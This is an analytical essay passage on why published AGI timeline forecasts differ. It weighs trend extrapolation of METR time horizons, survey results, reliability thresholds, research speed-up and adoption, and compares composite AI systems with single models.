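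A logistic curve through these two success rates, 60% and 70%, reaches 90% in mid-2029, which agrees with the forecast of 88–97% by 2030, but it doesn't reach 99% until about early 2036. Requiring 99% reliability instead of 90% would therefore delay the date by nearly seven years. This calculation rests on two rounded numbers, and "minimally sufficient quality" is a much lower standard than outperforming a top professional. Extrapolating METR's time horizons gave a shorter delay of about two and a half years for a larger increase in reliability, from 50% to 99%.

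### Do forecasters believe the trend?

Forecasters who agree on which event to predict and which data to use can still disagree about whether the trend will last. The panelists' answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about METR's benchmark show how much they trusted the trend.

When the survey opened in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run estimate. But the median expert didn't give eight hours a 50% chance until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so even if that means the first day of 2030, each doubling would take 29 months. In effect, the experts expected the trend to continue through the end of 2026 and then slow fourfold.

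The horizon would have reached eight hours in September 2027 if it had kept doubling every seven months, or in February 2027 if it had doubled every four months. Distrust of the trend therefore added at least two to three years to a forecast of a narrow, well-defined event. The general public's median forecast was 2037, another seven years later.

So far, the trend has predicted progress more accurately than the experts. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly the level that the median expert expected by December. If GPT-6 Astra can do week-long tasks half the time, as The Information reported, the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons would put its 80% horizon at seven to ten hours. A model may therefore have already reached an eight-hour 80% horizon, though that report is second-hand.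 Some panelists may also have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon.

Skeptics can reply that people have expected AGI too soon before. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern, based on limited data, in which forecasters place AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. AI Impacts' latest median forecast, at 18 years away, fits this pattern, but its 2016 median was 45 years away. If the forecast had stayed 45 years away, the predicted date would have moved eight years later by 2024, but it moved 19 years earlier.

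Forecasters who trust trends can still get very different dates if some use older data than others. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimated how much computation the human brain performs, then projected when AI developers could afford a comparable amount, with a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that putting newer trend data into models of this kind gives central estimates around 2030. By comparison, choosing between the four-month and seven-month doubling times moved the date for month-long tasks by only 11 to 19 months.

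AI Impacts published its answers in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, so a new round might give an earlier date than 2042. But the Forecasting Research Institute collected its answers more recently and got a later date, so the age of the answers can't explain that difference.

### Faster research, lower prices and slow adoption

Forecasters also disagree about whether AI will speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked how likely progress was to accelerate enough soon to fit the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasters were presumably the superforecasters, since the experts' estimate was already 20%.

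Making six years of progress in two is a threefold speed-up. If broad task performance is 24 years away at the present pace, a lasting speed-up of this size that began now would bring it 16 years closer. Giving this a 20% chance barely changes a forecaster's median estimate, because the other 80% of the probability stays where it was. A forecaster who considers the speed-up likely can therefore have a median estimate a decade or more earlier than one who gives it a 20% chance, even if they agree about everything else.

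Cost has a smaller effect on the estimates. If prices keep falling 5- to 13-fold a year, a system that costs five times as much as a person will match human cost in 8 to 12 months. A system that costs 100 times as much will take only about two to three years.

Adoption can take much longer. Sarma and colleagues note that US factories saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after they began to adopt it. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Adoption can explain why economists give later dates than AI researchers, but none of the events in the table requires widespread use, so it can't explain those dates unless respondents misread the question.

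### Could the choice of system explain decades?

The rough sizes below overlap, so they can't be added together. The last row shows how far composite systems led single models on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026.

| Difference between forecasts | Approximate effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks | 56 years |
| Broad professional work instead of long software tasks, same panel | 20 years |
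| Newer data in a brain-based model | 20 years |
| A lasting threefold speed-up of research | up to 16 years |
| Different framing of the same definition | 10–15 years |
| Dropping the condition "before 2100" | 7 years |
| Requiring 99% success instead of 90% | 7 years |
| Distrust of the trend, on one narrow question | 2–3 years or more |
| Recent or long-run doubling time | 1–1.5 years |
| Matching human cost instead of five times human cost | up to 1 year |
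| Composite system instead of single model | 2 weeks to 6 months |

Composite systems' measured leads over single models are far too short to explain why published timelines differ by decades, even though the measurements come from automatically graded benchmarks, which favor composite systems. The lead could be longer across a broad range of work if many kinds of work each needed a different tool or specialist, but it would have to be about 40 times the longest lead in the table to reach 20 years.

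Single models would take decades to match a composite system's score only if their progress almost stopped. If the composite system were six points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, single models would need 20 years to catch up at 0.3 points a year, but they have been gaining about 14 points a year.

Sarma and colleagues describe critics who think that current models lack essential abilities, such as an internal model of how the world works, and that more training won't supply them. If developers could supply those abilities by connecting a language model to other components, such as a program that reasons with explicit rules, composite systems might stay ahead of single models for a very long time. If nobody could, both kinds of system would need the same discovery, and the lead would remain short. A long lead therefore depends both on training failing to supply the missing abilities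 and on other components being able to provide them.

Researchers who think that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough don't all expect it to take long. In the poll that Playtech reports, 52.4% of researchers said that AGI needs such a breakthrough, and 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 18% must have said both, so they either expect the breakthrough soon or think that it has already happened.

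Many forecasts that seem to be about single models also assume that the model will be combined with other components. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect larger models to be sufficient for AGI also assume that those models will have suitable scaffolding, including tools and document search. Opponents of this view would need to show that the model and scaffolding together will fall short, since the scaffolding might fix a weakness in the model.

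The most direct test would compare two dates from the same forecaster for the same event, one for each kind of system. None of the estimates in the first table comes with such a pair. Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified come close, but the 22-month lead they implied now looks much too long.
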